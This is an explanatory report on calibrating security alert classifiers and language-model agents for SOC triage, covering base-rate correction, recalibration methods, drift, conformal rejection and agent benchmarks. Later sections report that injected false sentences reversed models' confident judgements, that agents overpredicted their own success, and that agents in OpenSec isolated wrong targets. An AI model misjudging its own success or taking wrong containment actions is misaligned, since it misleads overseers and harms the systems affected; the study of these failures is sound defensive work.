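Vendors and researchers often train and test classifiers on data with a far higher proportion of attacks than a SOC sees. Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on such data can be badly wrong in the SOC. If only the base rate differs, the score can be corrected exactly.

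It is easiest to derive with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. In this form, Bayes' theorem says that the odds after examining an alert equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. This ratio is how many times more often attacks produce such an alert than benign activity does. If a score s is calibrated on data with base rate π, then

s/(1 − s) = L × π/(1 − π)

Solving for L removes the old base rate. Multiplying by the odds at the new base rate, π′, gives the corrected odds:

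new odds = s/(1 − s) × (1 − π)/π × π′/(1 − π′)

If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the three factors for a score of 0.9 on balanced data are 9, 1 and 1/999. Multiplying them gives new odds of 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score on balanced data | Probability when 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

On balanced data, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 mean nearly the same thing. In a SOC, where malicious events are rare, an alert scored 0.99 is probably benign, while one scored 0.999 is about equally likely to be malicious or benign. A tool that rounds its scores to two decimal places therefore discards precision that matters.

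The difference in base rates can even reverse the meaning of a score. Attacks made up between 0.5% and 98% of the alerts in the eight datasets that Uetz and colleagues used. On the dataset with 98%, a calibrated score of 0.9 is below the base rate, so it is mild evidence that the alert is benign. The same evidence on the dataset with 0.5% would give a probability of attack of less than 0.1%.

The correction assumes that attacks look the same in both places, and that benign activity does too. This assumption fails when attackers change their methods. The correction also needs the new base rate, and an error in that rate changes the corrected score almost proportionally. If one alert in 500 is an attack instead of one in 1,000, the 0.9% becomes 1.8%. The base rate has to be the rate among the alerts that reach the model, because a filter that removes half of the benign alerts beforehand roughly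 doubles it.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Often nobody knows why the scores are off. A SOC can then leave the model as it is and learn a correction from alerts whose true labels it knows. The model must not have trained on these alerts, since its scores usually fit training data better than new data.

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It works with the logit, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), which is positive for scores above 0.5 and negative for scores below. The steps are:

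1. Calculate the logit of each labelled alert.
2. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, and convert the results back to probabilities.
3. Try different values of T and keep the one with the lowest log loss.

A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and a score of 0.1 into 0.25. This reduces overconfidence by pulling scores toward 0.5, but a score of 0.5 stays the same. Correcting the scores of the 20 alerts, or adjusting for a fall in the base rate, requires lowering every score, which temperature scaling can't do.

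Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and fits a and b by logistic regression on the labelled alerts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is 0. Including b lets Platt scaling correct for a new base rate, which requires adding a constant to the logit. The constant is −6.9 when moving from balanced data to one attack in 1,000. Platt scaling still assumes that an S-shaped curve relates the scores to the true probabilities.

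Isotonic regression drops that assumption and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The standard procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the alerts by score and labels each attack 1 and each benign alert 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value decreases. For example, if six alerts in order of score have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the algorithm pools the third and fourth, which are in the wrong order, and returns 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

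Every future alert with a top score would now get a probability of 100%, based on two attacks. This is the main danger of isotonic regression with little data. *Beyond ECE* (2026) covers 15 datasets, including ones on phishing and Android malware, and reports risky confidence profiles on many of them, particularly after isotonic calibration.

Temperature scaling estimates one number, Platt scaling two, and isotonic regression one for every step in its curve, so they need increasing amounts of data in that order. In a SOC, the number of attacks will limit calibration long before the number of alerts does. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, calibrated their detectors on 2,000 examples. In the running example, 2,000 random alerts would contain about two attacks, far too few for any of the three methods. The SOC could add attacks from past incidents or tests, calibrate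 on the combined set, and then use the base-rate formula to adjust the scores back to the real attack rate.

None of the calibration methods can reverse the order of two alerts, although isotonic regression can create ties. A model that ranks a stealthy attack below routine software updates will still do so after calibration, as Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) stress in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*.

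### Why the average error can look excellent

When nearly all alerts are benign, a model can get a very low ECE by being right about the benign ones. Suppose the classifier with 99% detection gives a score of 0.9 to every alert it flags (10 attacks and 100 benign alerts, after rounding) and 0 to the rest. Only one in 11 flagged alerts is an attack, so the score is about ten times too high on every alert an analyst will look at. But only 110 of the 10,000 alerts are flagged, so the ECE is 0.011 (the share flagged) × 0.81 (the gap between the score and the actual attack rate), or about 0.009.

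| Scores | ECE | Largest gap | Brier score | Balanced Brier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if flagged, 0 otherwise | 0.009 | 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.99 |
| 1/11 if flagged, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 for every alert | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.50 |
| 0 for every alert | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.50 |

A program that scores every alert 0 gets a better ECE than the classifier. Matsubara and colleagues found the same distortion in a simulation. They trained a model on data with 1% positive cases and tested it on data with none, so every positive probability it gave was too high. Yet its ECE was 0.0094, which looks better than the 0.0138 of a correctly calibrated model on balanced data.

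The largest gap, or maximum calibration error, does expose the classifier's problem, but one benign alert alone in a bin can produce a gap of 0.9. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out for this reason. Giving every bin the same number of alerts, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers more resilient for ECE, would hide the problem. With ten such bins, the top one would hold the 110 flagged alerts and 890 others, and the largest gap would shrink from 0.81 to 0.09. The choice of bins also made a large difference in Matsubara and colleagues' results on a dataset of web pages with few positive cases. One model's largest gap was 0.54 with bins of equal width and 0.02 with bins of equal size, while its ECE was 0.0043.

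Their own metric, test-based calibration error, is the percentage of predictions that are statistically incompatible with the outcomes in their bins. For that same model, it was 60%.

Uetz and colleagues use the balanced Brier score, shown in the last column. It averages the squared errors of attacks and benign alerts separately, gives the two averages equal weight and subtracts the result from 1. They chose it because it prevents a program that scores everything 0 from getting a good result. However, it also gives the misleading score of 0.9 a far better result than the correct score of 1/11, because equal weighting rewards scores that would be calibrated if half of all alerts were attacks. Giving every true alert a 1 and every false alert a 0 is perfect separation, which a calibrated model rarely achieves, but Uetz and colleagues describe it as perfect calibration. The balanced score is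 reasonable for comparing tools across datasets, but it is a poor test of whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack.

The ordinary Brier score is more useful when compared with a baseline. Giving every alert the base rate, which does nothing to tell alerts apart, would score 0.0010. The classifier scores 0.0081, which is eight times worse. The corrected classifier scores 0.0009, barely better than the baseline, even though it narrows 10,000 alerts down to 110. At this base rate, the Brier score can detect inflated probabilities but hardly reflects how well a classifier narrows down the alerts.

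A SOC can check a confidence score most directly by counting the attacks among high-scoring alerts, which analysts investigate anyway. If 10 of one day's 110 flagged alerts are attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5% to 16%, so one day's data is enough to rule out a true share of 90%. The SOC should also count each type of alert separately, because *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel out within one bin of scores. Scores could be far too high for network alerts and too low for suspicious logins, and still look right on average. The SOC also needs to investigate a sample of low-scoring alerts, which this count leaves out.

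### Measurements on security data

Lan and colleagues tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions. Their 47,611 test examples came from four benchmarks, and 88% were attacks. Temperature scaling made a large difference to the probabilities of Prompt Guard 2, a specialised classifier, and none to its decisions:

| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | Before | After temperature scaling |
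|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.821 | 0.571 |
| Brier score | 0.817 | 0.439 |
| Log loss | 5.064 | 1.104 |
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 93% | 93% |
| Average score of missed attacks | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Recalibration took the classifier from almost certain to fairly sure that the attacks it missed were benign, but its ECE was still very poor at 0.571. Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to produce calibrated probabilities, did little better without recalibration, at 0.541. Giving every example a score of 0.88 would have produced a Brier score of 0.104, better than any of the systems tested. The comparison is a little unfair, because choosing that score requires knowing the share of attacks in advance, and Lan and colleagues caution that their pooled figures describe this mixture and not natural traffic. Even so, it shows that a claim of calibrated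 training is little assurance that a model's scores will be calibrated on somebody else's data.

Platt's extra term seems to have mattered in a study of Android malware. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, recalibrated a neural network on 200 apps and tested it on 800 others, three quarters of them malware. The ECE was 0.101 before recalibration, 0.099 after temperature scaling and 0.031 after Platt scaling. A likely explanation is that the network's training gave extra weight to the rarer class, here the benign apps, which would push all its malware scores down, a shift that temperature scaling can't undo. On types of malware missing from the calibration data, the ranking reversed, and the uncorrected scores had the lowest Brier score and log loss.

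*Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports far smaller ECEs, between 0.07% and 0.38% for earlier intrusion detection systems and about 0.02% for its own. These figures compare confidence with accuracy, so a model that is always fully confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. A very low ECE may therefore only mean that the benchmark was easy. *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that all its models were well calibrated by ECE and maximum calibration error and did not need recalibration. Yet its ordinary neural networks misclassified some of the samples they were most certain about, which are the cases a SOC would be most likely to automate.

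*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap between the average and the difficult cases. Temperature scaling reduced one prompt-injection detector's ECE from 0.011 to 0.005, but its Brier score fell only from 0.0116 to 0.0108. The detector still flagged just as many of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks, because their scores were on the wrong side of 0.5 and temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5.

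Studies of triage itself provide less evidence on calibration. Chowdhury and Tanvir applied Platt scaling to one classifier and isotonic regression to another, then published reliability diagrams but no ECE or Brier scores. Their simulation changed the threshold along with the scores, so its results don't separate the effect of calibration from that of the new threshold.

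## Do the measurements still hold when attacks change?

A detection rate or reliability diagram applies to next month's alerts only if they resemble the alerts used to produce it, and in security they often don't. This problem is called concept drift, which *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), following Gama and colleagues, defines as a change over time in the relation between a model's input data and what it predicts.

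### What changes, and why the labels come late

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of change. The inputs can change, as when a company adopts new remote-access software and its login records start to look different. The base rate can change, as when a wave of phishing raises the share of alerts that are attacks. The meaning of an input can also change. If attackers start using a remote-control program that only the IT department used before, an alert about that program becomes more likely to indicate an attack. Strictly, only a change of meaning is concept drift, but security researchers use the term for all three because it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a model's errors. The formula in the previous section corrects only for a change in the base rate.

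Some drift has causes unrelated to attackers, such as firmware updates and new user behaviour (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026, *FIRCE*). Attackers cause the rest, and they have a reason to keep doing so because malware earns its authors less money once security products recognise it.

Labels also lag behind. Researchers often label Android apps by counting how many antivirus engines flag each one. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which these counts took about a year to settle. The study also excluded apps that only one to three engines had flagged, about 13% of the collection it drew on, because their correct label was uncertain. A SOC may never get a label at all. When a tool closes an alert from a real attack, nobody learns of the mistake unless the attack is discovered some other way, and a model later trained on that alert will treat it as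 benign.

### Testing in date order

Researchers commonly test classifiers by cross-validation. They split the data at random into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. With malware, this lets a model train on apps from 2016 and then classify closely related apps from 2014, an advantage no real system has because it can't train on future apps.

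Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much test design matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malware. They set three rules for a fair test: all training apps must predate all test apps, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test data must be realistic. The second rule matters because, if the malware is old and the benign apps are new, a classifier can do well just by recognising which Android functions existed at the time.

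The table shows F1 scores for two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of flagged apps that are malware. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Malware in training and test data | Split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% | Random | 0.98 | 0.97 |
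| 90% | Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When a realistic 10% of apps are malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones lowers Drebin's F1 by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% are malware, F1 seems to drop very little, but labeling every app malware would give an F1 of 0.95 on such data. An unrealistic share of malware can therefore hide the effect of drift.

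Pendlebury and colleagues also propose a measure called area under time, which is essentially the average of a classifier's monthly F1 scores. Over 24 months it was 0.64 for a neural network, 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, even though MaMaDroid had the best figures of the three in the original papers.

Retraining helps, but the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may still be inconsistent over time. Herzog and colleagues gave ten Android classifiers 400 newly labelled apps a month and followed them for 30 months, to the end of 2024. F1 trended downward for all ten, but the decline was mild on Barbero and colleagues' data and absent on two other datasets, so a SOC can't assume its own classifiers will decay at a published rate. Most of this evidence also concerns Android apps, which, unlike most alerts, are available in large public collections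 with dates.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a model can be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity, when a case resembles the training data but similar cases have had different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a case is unlike anything in the training data. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

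An ordinary confidence score reflects ambiguity much better than unfamiliarity. Suppose a classifier scores login alerts by the number of failed logins in an hour, x, and its training alerts had between 0 and 20. Training has produced the logit 0.5(x − 10), which gives these scores:

| Failed logins | Score | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | Ambiguous, since attacks and benign alerts both had about 10 |
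| 20 | 0.993 | Familiar, and nearly always an attack |
| 200 | Above 0.999999 | Unfamiliar, since no training alert had more than 20 |

The classifier's confidence score rises with an alert's distance from the boundary between the two classes. An alert with 200 failed logins is far from that boundary and from all the data, so it gets the highest score with the least evidence to support it. The alert might come from a backup program that keeps retrying an expired password. Recalibrating the score on familiar alerts would not reveal the problem, because none of them has 200 failed logins.

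An attacker who logs in with a stolen password is even harder to detect. The classifier uses only failed logins, and this attack has none, so the score is 0.007. A measure of distance from the training data would not flag the attack either, even though it is new to the SOC, because many benign alerts also had no failed logins.

Tomsett and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has learned to tell enemy vehicles apart partly by their camouflage. When a vehicle appears in a pattern absent from the training data, a well-designed system should report high epistemic uncertainty, so that the analyst knows not to rely on the label. To do that, the system has to estimate how far an input is from its training data. Tomsett and colleagues describe several methods, all with unsolved problems, and add that it is hard even to define what would make such an estimate correct.

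The two kinds of uncertainty need different responses. For an ambiguous alert, an analyst can look for evidence the model didn't have, such as whether the employee was travelling. An unfamiliar alert deserves investigation too, but it is also worth labelling and adding to the training data, since there may be more like it.

### Conformal prediction on ten examples

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one label, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how strange an example would be if it had a given label. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives that label.

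Suppose a SOC has set aside ten confirmed attacks for calibration, with these nonconformity scores for the label "attack":

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70

A new alert arrives and the classifier gives it a 0.65 probability of being an attack, so its nonconformity score for "attack" is 0.35. Three of the ten calibration attacks are at least as strange. The p-value is the share of examples at least as strange as the new one, counting the new one itself:

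p(attack) = (3 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.36

Barrett and colleagues use this version. Barbero and colleagues leave out the added ones, which would give 0.30.

The same alert has a nonconformity score of 0.65 for the label "benign". If none of ten benign calibration alerts scores that high, p(benign) is 1/11, or about 0.09. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate, ε. The set is {attack} when ε = 0.1, but it contains both labels when ε = 0.05, so the SOC knows that the classifier can't rule out either label at that error rate.

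The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Among 10 calibration attacks and a new one, the new attack is then equally likely to have any rank from most to least strange. With ε = 0.1, the set leaves out "attack" only if the new attack is the strangest of the 11, which has a probability of at most 1 in 11. Drift breaks the exchangeability assumption. If attackers adopt a new method that the classifier scores low, new attacks may almost always be the strangest, and the set will then nearly always leave out the correct label.

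The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when attacks are rare. With ε = 0.1, the sets may leave out "benign" for one benign alert in ten. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts and ten attacks a day, that could be about 1,000 alerts, so a set containing only "attack" can mean far less than a 90% chance of an attack. With only ten attacks in the calibration set, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, so "attack" stays in every set when ε is 0.05. Ruling out "attack" at an ε of 0.01 would take at least 99 confirmed attacks in the calibration set.

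Conformal prediction alone does not correct overconfidence. The alert with 200 failed logins has a nonconformity score of almost 0 for "attack". Every calibration attack scores at least as high, so the alert's p-value is 1. Detecting unfamiliar alerts requires a nonconformity score that contains information the classifier's probability lacks. One option is to train several neural networks and measure their combined uncertainty, which depends partly on how much they disagree. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tested this by training on unpacked programs and evaluating on packed ones, whose code is compressed or encrypted. A conformal method accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions with the networks' combined uncertainty than with a probability.

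### Rejecting what doesn't fit

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses p-values differently, to decide whether to accept a classifier's label without changing it. The system calculates the p-value of the predicted label, known as its credibility, and rejects the prediction if this falls below a threshold for that label. Rejected files go into quarantine for an analyst or another tool. The system does not use the coverage guarantee, but treats low credibility as a warning that the guarantee's assumptions may have failed.

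The original test of Transcend created drift by merging two Android datasets, which probably made drifting apps too easy to spot. On one measure, the test malware differed from the training malware by 697 in that data, compared with an average of 190 in the apps that Barbero and colleagues later took from a single collection. Transcend was also impractical because it retrained the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their improved system, Transcendent, takes between 11.5 and 46 hours, depending on the version. The fastest version sets aside one group of apps for calibration. Another divides the training data into ten parts, calibrates a separate model on each, and decides by majority vote whether to accept a prediction.

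Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent with Drebin on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014, then tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted calibration apps while rejecting less than 15% of all calibration apps.

| Area under time for F1, 48 months | One calibration group | Ten-part vote |
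|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Predictions accepted by credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Predictions accepted by the classifier's probability | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The classifier was worse than random within a year without rejection, but the version that used rejection with one calibration group kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. Rejections began near the 15% limit and rose each year, averaging 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues compare this workload with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, though a small SOC might manage fewer.

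They report that every prediction rejected by two versions of Transcendent would have been wrong, because F1 on the rejected apps was 0. An F1 of 0 doesn't show this, because F1 ignores benign apps that a classifier labels correctly. If an evaluator rejected only apps labelled benign, F1 would be 0 however many of those labels were right. The dataset contains only about 14 malicious apps a day, so at least 12 of the 26 daily rejections must have been benign. The rejected predictions could all have been wrong only if Drebin had labelled every one of those benign apps as malware.

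Barbero and colleagues also credit the p-values for the large advantage over raw probabilities. With one calibration group, however, an app's credibility depends only on its predicted label and its distance from Drebin's decision boundary, so a separate distance threshold for each label could reject exactly the same apps. The p-values add no further information about the apps, and the advantage must come from how the thresholds were set or how distances were converted to probabilities. Drebin's results without rejection also differ between the two comparisons (0.44 and 0.41 with one calibration group), so the classifier probably didn't make the same decisions in both.

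The results outside Android are encouraging. On Windows programs from 2017, rejection by probability failed when drifting malware surged in the sixth month, while Transcendent rejected more files and made no additional errors. Rejection by probability worked much better on PDF files collected over five weeks, which drifted little. This fits the idea that a classifier's own confidence is most useful when the classifier is unlikely to meet anything new.

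### Newer tests of rejection

Herzog and colleagues tested 16 ways of ranking predictions by confidence on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Each month they set a rejection threshold from the previous six months' scores, without using labels, aiming to refer 400 apps to analysts. For most classifiers, rejection lowered F1 on the remaining predictions because it removed correct detections faster than errors. Rejection raised F1 for all four Transcendent configurations. These used one threshold for both labels, and p-values can help with a shared threshold because they compare each app with others that have the same predicted label.

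High accuracy did not guarantee good confidence scores. At every labelling budget, some other classifier ranked its errors better than the one with the highest F1. Novelty detection can also fail, as it did with CADE, which flags apps that lie far from others in their class but whose errors were concentrated among apps it scored as typical. Lorenzo Cavallaro co-authored this study and the original papers on TESSERACT, Transcend and Transcendent, so much of the evidence on rejection comes from one line of research. Tests by unconnected groups would strengthen that evidence more than another dataset would.

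Some newer systems combine rejection with learning. *DRMD* (2025) trains a malware detector to label each sample as malicious or benign, or reject it, so it can reject a sample on arrival instead of at the end of the month. Analysts label the rejected samples, which then become training data.

Barrett and colleagues applied conformal methods to intrusion detection, using traffic from ten household devices. F1 was above 0.999 for every version, but the test was easy because the attacks were mostly floods of traffic, and the new attack in the drift data was another flood. One version never triggered retraining and still had an F1 of 0.9999, so retraining was hardly needed to handle the drift. They acknowledge the narrow range of attacks and the close match between the training and test data. Data theft, or an attacker's movement from one machine to the next, would be a harder test.

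### Attackers who aim to look familiar

These studies mostly measure natural drift, in which malware changes but nobody is trying to fool the rejection system. An attacker who expects a rejection system wants the classifier to give the wrong label with enough confidence that no person reviews it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) counts an attack as an overall success only when the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector does not select it for review.

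High confidence and low novelty are weaker evidence of safety when an attacker can influence them. Herzog and colleagues limit their claims to natural drift. A SOC that uses rejection to decide which alerts to close should still check some that look familiar, and should prefer evidence that an attacker can't easily alter, such as network records from a separate sensor.

### Monitoring before the labels arrive

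The most direct sign of drift is a rising error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that methods based on error rates need true labels immediately, and malware labels usually arrive much later. Until labels arrive, a SOC can watch the inputs, the scores and the number of rejections. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model is getting worse and a possible trigger for retraining. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), models retrained when drift was detected were about as accurate as models retrained on a fixed schedule, and needed far fewer retrainings.

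A SOC can use p-values to check whether its alerts have changed. Suppose it compares each new alert with a large set of past alerts, regardless of their labels. If nothing has changed, about 10% of new alerts should have a p-value of 0.1 or less. With 10,000 alerts a day, that is 1,000, give or take about 60. A count of 1,500 would mean something had changed, but the cause could be an attack, a software update or a broken sensor.

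This check will mostly detect changes in benign activity. If a day had ten attacks and all of them used a new method, they would add at most ten to the count, which is well within its normal variation. A change in what an alert means may not affect the count at all. For example, when attackers start using the IT department's remote-control program, the alerts can look just as they did before.

A fall in confirmed attacks is ambiguous evidence too. Suppose there are ten attacks a day and drift cuts a classifier's detection rate from 90% to 50%. Analysts would confirm five attacks a day among its flags instead of nine, but a drop in attacks could cause the same fall. The missed attacks are among the closed alerts, where they are hard to find. If analysts checked 100 random closed alerts a day, they would find a missed attack about once every 100 days before the detection rate fell and once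 every 20 days afterward. It could take months to be sure that the rate had changed.

Simulated attacks give a quicker measurement, because the SOC knows their labels in advance. With ten simulations a day, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 50% would be obvious within a week, but only if they included the methods the classifier had started to miss.

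## Do language-model agents know when not to act?

Classifiers score every alert, but a language-model agent may recommend closing an alert, escalating it or containing a threat without giving a score. To know how likely the recommendation is to be right, a SOC then has to get a score some other way.

### Four sources of a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the probability of the word "attack" can serve as a score. This works less well when the model writes its reasoning first, because the verdict then mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. Its probability may be close to 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

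A simpler method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number, known as stated or verbalized confidence. A SOC can also run the same question several times with some randomness and measure agreement, so if four of five runs answer "attack", the score is 0.8. A separate verifier, either a different model or the same one with a new prompt, can also read the answer and estimate whether it is right.

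*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists drawbacks of the first three methods. Token probabilities require access through the vendor's programming interface, repeated runs are expensive, and stated confidence may reflect habits of language instead of real uncertainty. A verifier also costs money, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

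*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, although confidence fell too little on harder questions. Many models also rounded their confidence to the nearest 5%, though reasoning models did so less. Steps of 5% are far too coarse for a SOC, where most alerts warrant a probability well below 5%.

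Scores that cluster around a few values also limit how much a SOC can automate. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measured the share of cases a system could decide alone while staying at least 95% accurate. The share was close to zero with a language model's raw probability and 42% with a calibrated score that drew on term frequencies.

### Confidence in a threat-intelligence test

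Analysts read reports on past intrusions to learn which hacking groups, vulnerabilities and techniques to look for. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested how well language models extract this information from long reports. Two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had an average stated confidence of at least 80%, but only 5% to 32% of their extractions were right. For vulnerabilities, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.84 to 0.94 using stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 when confidence was measured by agreement across five runs. A more capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94 for stated confidence.

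These errors are partly due to a strict answer key, which lists only the main entities in each incident. Qian estimates that 66% of the extractions marked wrong were background details, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack that the report mentions. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the key, and only about 1% had no support in the report. When Qian rescored agreement using labels that allowed for these differences, agreement's calibration error fell in five of six comparisons, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38. Other language models supplied those labels, so the rescored figures are uncertain too.

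Agreement was more useful for deciding what to check first. In all six combinations of cheap model and entity type, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points higher among the 30% of extractions with the highest agreement than among all extractions. When DeepSeek extracted hacking groups, half of the top 30% were right, compared with 32% overall.

However, agreement between runs does not protect against false information in the source. Qian added one sentence containing a false attribution to the text of each of 45 test cases, which reversed between 96% and 100% of the models' high-confidence judgements. All five runs read the same false sentence, so they can all agree on a wrong answer. Verifiers had the same weakness. In up to 27% of cases, models linked a made-up vulnerability to the incident even after reading a sentence that explicitly described it as unrelated.

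Common ways of adapting a model don't necessarily improve its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised the expected calibration error (ECE) for vulnerabilities from 0.28 to 0.35. After further training on the task, the ECE was 0.91.

### Agents that predict their own success

An investigation involves many steps, any of which can go wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether an agent running on the same model would complete a task. They used 100 difficult coding tasks, so the results may not carry over to security. But the design resembles a common proposal for SOCs, in which the system acts alone when confident and otherwise asks a person.

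| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved, and their AUROCs were not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reading the finished work seemed to make the predictions slightly worse, perhaps because a plausible answer raised the models' confidence, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

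Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, while Platt scaling lowered ECE to 0.01. But the predictions were so poor at ranking successes above failures that nearly all the recalibrated ones must be close to 35%, the average success rate, so they would not help a SOC decide which work to check.

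Agreement between models from different companies was no better. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

Access to evidence can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that return noisy information, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. A SOC agent also relies mainly on search tools, though it searches logs instead of the web.

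### OpenSec: agents with permission to contain

Poor self-assessment does more damage when an agent can disconnect machines. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an intrusion that an agent investigates while it is still going on. A second language model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, finds data and tries to take it out of the network. The agent has 15 steps by default. At each step it can search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. Barnes scores only the containment actions the agent carries out, not those it recommends.

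Each model played 40 episodes. The fourth column in this table comes from dividing the third by the second.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong target | Wrong target, among episodes with containment | First containment (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
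| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, and concludes that the models lack restraint more than the ability to detect attacks. He calls this a "calibration gap", but OpenSec measures how readily an agent acts and how often it acts on the wrong target. Neither usual meaning of calibration applies, because OpenSec collects no probabilities to compare with outcomes and involves no person deciding how far to trust the agent.

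Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful than GPT-5.2 mostly because it contained nothing in 15 episodes. When it did act, it hit a wrong target 72% of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek. All four models took roughly three wrong actions for every seven correct ones. Acting less often is not clearly better in OpenSec, because every episode contains a real attack that continues until the agent contains it.

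The scoring does not penalize this. A correct containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and failing to contain the attack loses nothing. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, an action raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being correct. Penalties are also capped for each type of action, so once an agent reaches the cap, further mistakes of that type lose no points. DeepSeek got the highest total score and Sonnet the lowest. Barnes warns that the total is not enough to judge whether a model is ready for use.

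A larger gap is that OpenSec includes an attack in every episode. It therefore can't measure how often an agent would isolate a machine when nothing is wrong, which a SOC needs to know. The 82.5% is the share of attack episodes with at least one mistake, so it is not a false positive rate in the usual sense.

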